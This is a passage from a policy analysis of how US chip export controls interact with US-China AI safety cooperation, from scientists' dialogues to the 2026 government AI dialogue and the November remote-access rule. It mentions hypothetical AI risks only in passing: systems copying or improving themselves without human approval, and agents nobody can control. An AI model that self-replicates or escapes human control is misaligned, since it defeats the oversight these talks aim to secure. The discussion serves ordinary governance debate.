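BIS issued its memory-chip rule sixteen days later. The next day, China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment, but it did not withdraw the nuclear statement.

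### Scientists and companies

Researchers from the two countries also meet without their governments, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023, the month of BIS's second chip rule. In Beijing the following March, its participants, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and China's Andrew Yao, agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as not copying or improving themselves without human approval and not helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after Washington restricted the H20. Its published statements cover dangerous models but not chip exports.

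These meetings continued through every round of controls, though scientists can agree more easily than governments because their agreements bind nobody. The one clear setback came in March 2025, when BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that had helped to host the Beijing meeting, on its Entity List. The Wire China reported that the blacklisting was set to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The Shanghai meeting still went ahead four months later, so the listing seems to have harmed one partner and not the whole exchange.

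Xiao says that besides discussing the dangers, participants in these exchanges try to agree on what their terms mean and discuss confidence-building measures, which are steps that reassure a rival without disarming anyone. She worries about securitisation, which means presenting a technology as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. She argues that when countries distrust each other, a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

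Seventeen Chinese companies made their safety pledge in December 2024, the same month as the memory-chip rule. The signers included Baidu, the model developer Zhipu AI and Huawei, which has perhaps the most reason to resent American controls. According to the China Media Project, the pledge proposed a system for testing models, including red-teaming, in which testers put difficult questions to a model to see whether its answers are safe. Because the companies made the pledge at home, it is weak evidence about cooperation with Washington, but it shows that anger at the controls did not stop them from making safety commitments.

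The safety commitments that Chinese companies signed have been slow to show results. According to Anthropic's figures, few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations, which suggests that signing the commitments was easier than carrying them out. The companies take political testing more seriously because it is mandatory. The China Media Project notes that any model must pass the internet regulator's standards before it can legally launch in China.

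Zhipu's case is the best support for the Chinese complaint. In May 2024 the company joined American and European developers in a set of international safety commitments made in Seoul. In January 2025 BIS added it to the Entity List, saying that its research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. If BIS was right, the safety pledge didn't excuse the military work, but other Chinese companies could see that the pledge hadn't protected Zhipu. Zhipu didn't withdraw in protest, and later in 2025 the China Media Project found that it was still regularly sending people to international safety meetings.

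### The AI dialogue of September 2026

Government talks resumed after Washington eased some controls. BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Trump visited Beijing in May, and in July news came that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. The Chinese government went ahead even though Chinese commentators were suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that these commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and that they expected tighter controls to follow.

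He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set up the AI dialogue during trade consultations on September 20 to 23 and immediately held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The announcement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Both governments promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the governments differed mainly over the name, with the Americans calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese keeping "AI".

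Trump was publicly the more reluctant of the two presidents. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Washington was not pressing for many commitments, which any criticism of Beijing for avoiding them should take into account.

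Bessent's agenda was more ambitious. He said future sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added pre-release testing of advanced models, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. A senior American official was therefore willing to discuss loss of control directly with China, though BIS left it out of the reasons for its chip rules.

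The incident channel remained only loosely defined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the September summit had produced no formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

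### The November chip rule as a test

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* confirmed that the Treasury had helped write it. Bessent, who headed the Treasury, was also in charge of the American side of the AI dialogue. If new controls derail safety talks, this one was likely to do so. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.

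A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman made Beijing's usual accusation that Washington was stretching the concept of national security, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Commerce Ministry went a little further, saying the rule violated understandings between the two presidents.

The controls seem to have had little effect on what the leaders said about AI at the summit. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* noted that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's published account mentioned chips. In China's account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few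 results* (2026) gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the public has only Bessent's word for it. This fits the sceptics' view that Beijing prefers to avoid firm commitments. It fits equally well with Washington preferring to avoid them, since the White House could have published the promise itself.

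Over the following days China kept the other channels open. The two militaries held a working group on accidents at sea in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, as the rule was taking effect, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). On November 24 China extended its suspension of the mineral export ban. The two governments had meanwhile set the next AI session for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI Dialogue Takes the Stage") in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

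The rule may still have done harm. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told reporters that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it had many options left. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which quotes him, adds that China's response will depend on how the rule affects Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's analysts doubted that the US Commerce Department would enforce the rule properly. China may have stayed calm because it didn't yet expect to suffer much.

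### Taiwan, tariffs and the trouble with timing

These cases are few, and other quarrels moved at the same time as the chip controls.

| Event | US restriction shortly before | Other disputes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Withdrawal of licences to supply Huawei | Tariffs on electric cars | No second session under Biden |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Halt to some TSMC chip shipments | Taiwan arms sales, Trump's election | Statement stood, no further AI talks under Biden |
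| Chinese company pledge, December 2024 | Memory-chip rule | China's ban on mineral exports | Few published safety results |
| Scientists' meeting in Shanghai, July 2025 | Blacklisting of the Beijing institute, H20 restriction | Tariff war | Unofficial dialogues continued |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | None as large, and H200 sales had opened in January | Trade truce, Taiwan | Summit went ahead after the November rule |

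BIS has issued new controls so often since 2022 that one precedes almost any setback or success in cooperation. In 2026 the United States eased sales first and talks followed, as one would expect if the Chinese claim were right. But a trade truce came with the easing, and either could have made the talks possible. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the dialogue was part of an eight-point package that included a $30 billion arrangement to cut tariffs. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought Beijing's aims at the May summit included preventing new tariffs and export controls and getting Washington to restrain Taiwan. China might agree to talk about AI to get any of these.

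The occasions when Beijing broke off talks and gave its reason are better evidence. In August 2022 it suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. It also suspended climate talks. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing is clearly willing to punish Washington by ending talks on an unrelated danger, and to say so, but it has not publicly ended AI safety talks over chips. Within weeks of the first chip rule in October 2022, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks.

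This argument doesn't account for quiet failures, though. A government can let talks lapse without announcing it, just by not setting a date. Outsiders will then struggle to tell whether a chip rule offended it, whether it was waiting for an American election, or whether it was never very interested. Any of these could explain why the Geneva talks have had no second session.

### Keeping safety talks apart from chips

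If chip restrictions and cooperation on AI safety interfere with each other, one remedy is to handle them separately. People on both sides recommend this, but they mean different things by it.

The American position is that China should discuss safety even while the controls stay in place. Biden's officials argued this in Geneva, and Amodei has argued it since. Bessent has been the plainest, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the promise of human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that access to rented chips had been "curtailed".

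In the Chinese version, Washington should stop treating AI safety as part of containment. In May 2026 Xiao proposed stronger communication channels for major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing, and within six months Bessent was describing both as goals of the new dialogue. Xiao's request for a "shift in mindset" has had less success. Fu Ying's position makes it even harder to set chips aside and work on safety, since she sees the attempt to block Chinese technology as a safety problem in itself.

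Another practical obstacle is that the AI dialogue sits inside the trade consultation mechanism, where He and Bessent also handle tariffs. Both men have authority and influence with their presidents, which not every expert group has, but a breakdown over trade could also end the AI talks. The current truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

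Some people who fear advanced AI oppose separating chip controls from AI safety. Goldstein and Salib would trade chip restrictions for limits on the pace of AI development, and alesziegler wanted any controls openly tied to a Chinese refusal to negotiate. Both plans need a clear link between chips and safety, because the United States can't offer to lift restrictions in safety talks after insisting that the two are unrelated. Beijing will predictably object that offering chips in return for safety promises shows the restrictions were a bargaining tool all along.

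How far the two governments can separate safety talks from the chip dispute probably depends on what they want to promise. They can set up a hotline or make a statement on nuclear weapons without knowing how many processors the other side has. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed a somewhat harder topic in the Chinese magazine Caixin. His article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US-China AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next"), calls for the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such duties on its own companies without counting chips, though it would have to trust the other's tests or ask to see them.

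A limit on training frontier models would be different, because governments would have to track chips to verify compliance, and China's internet regulator already distrusts tracking functions. Negotiating a training limit would therefore mean discussing the chip controls again, whichever committee was responsible for them.
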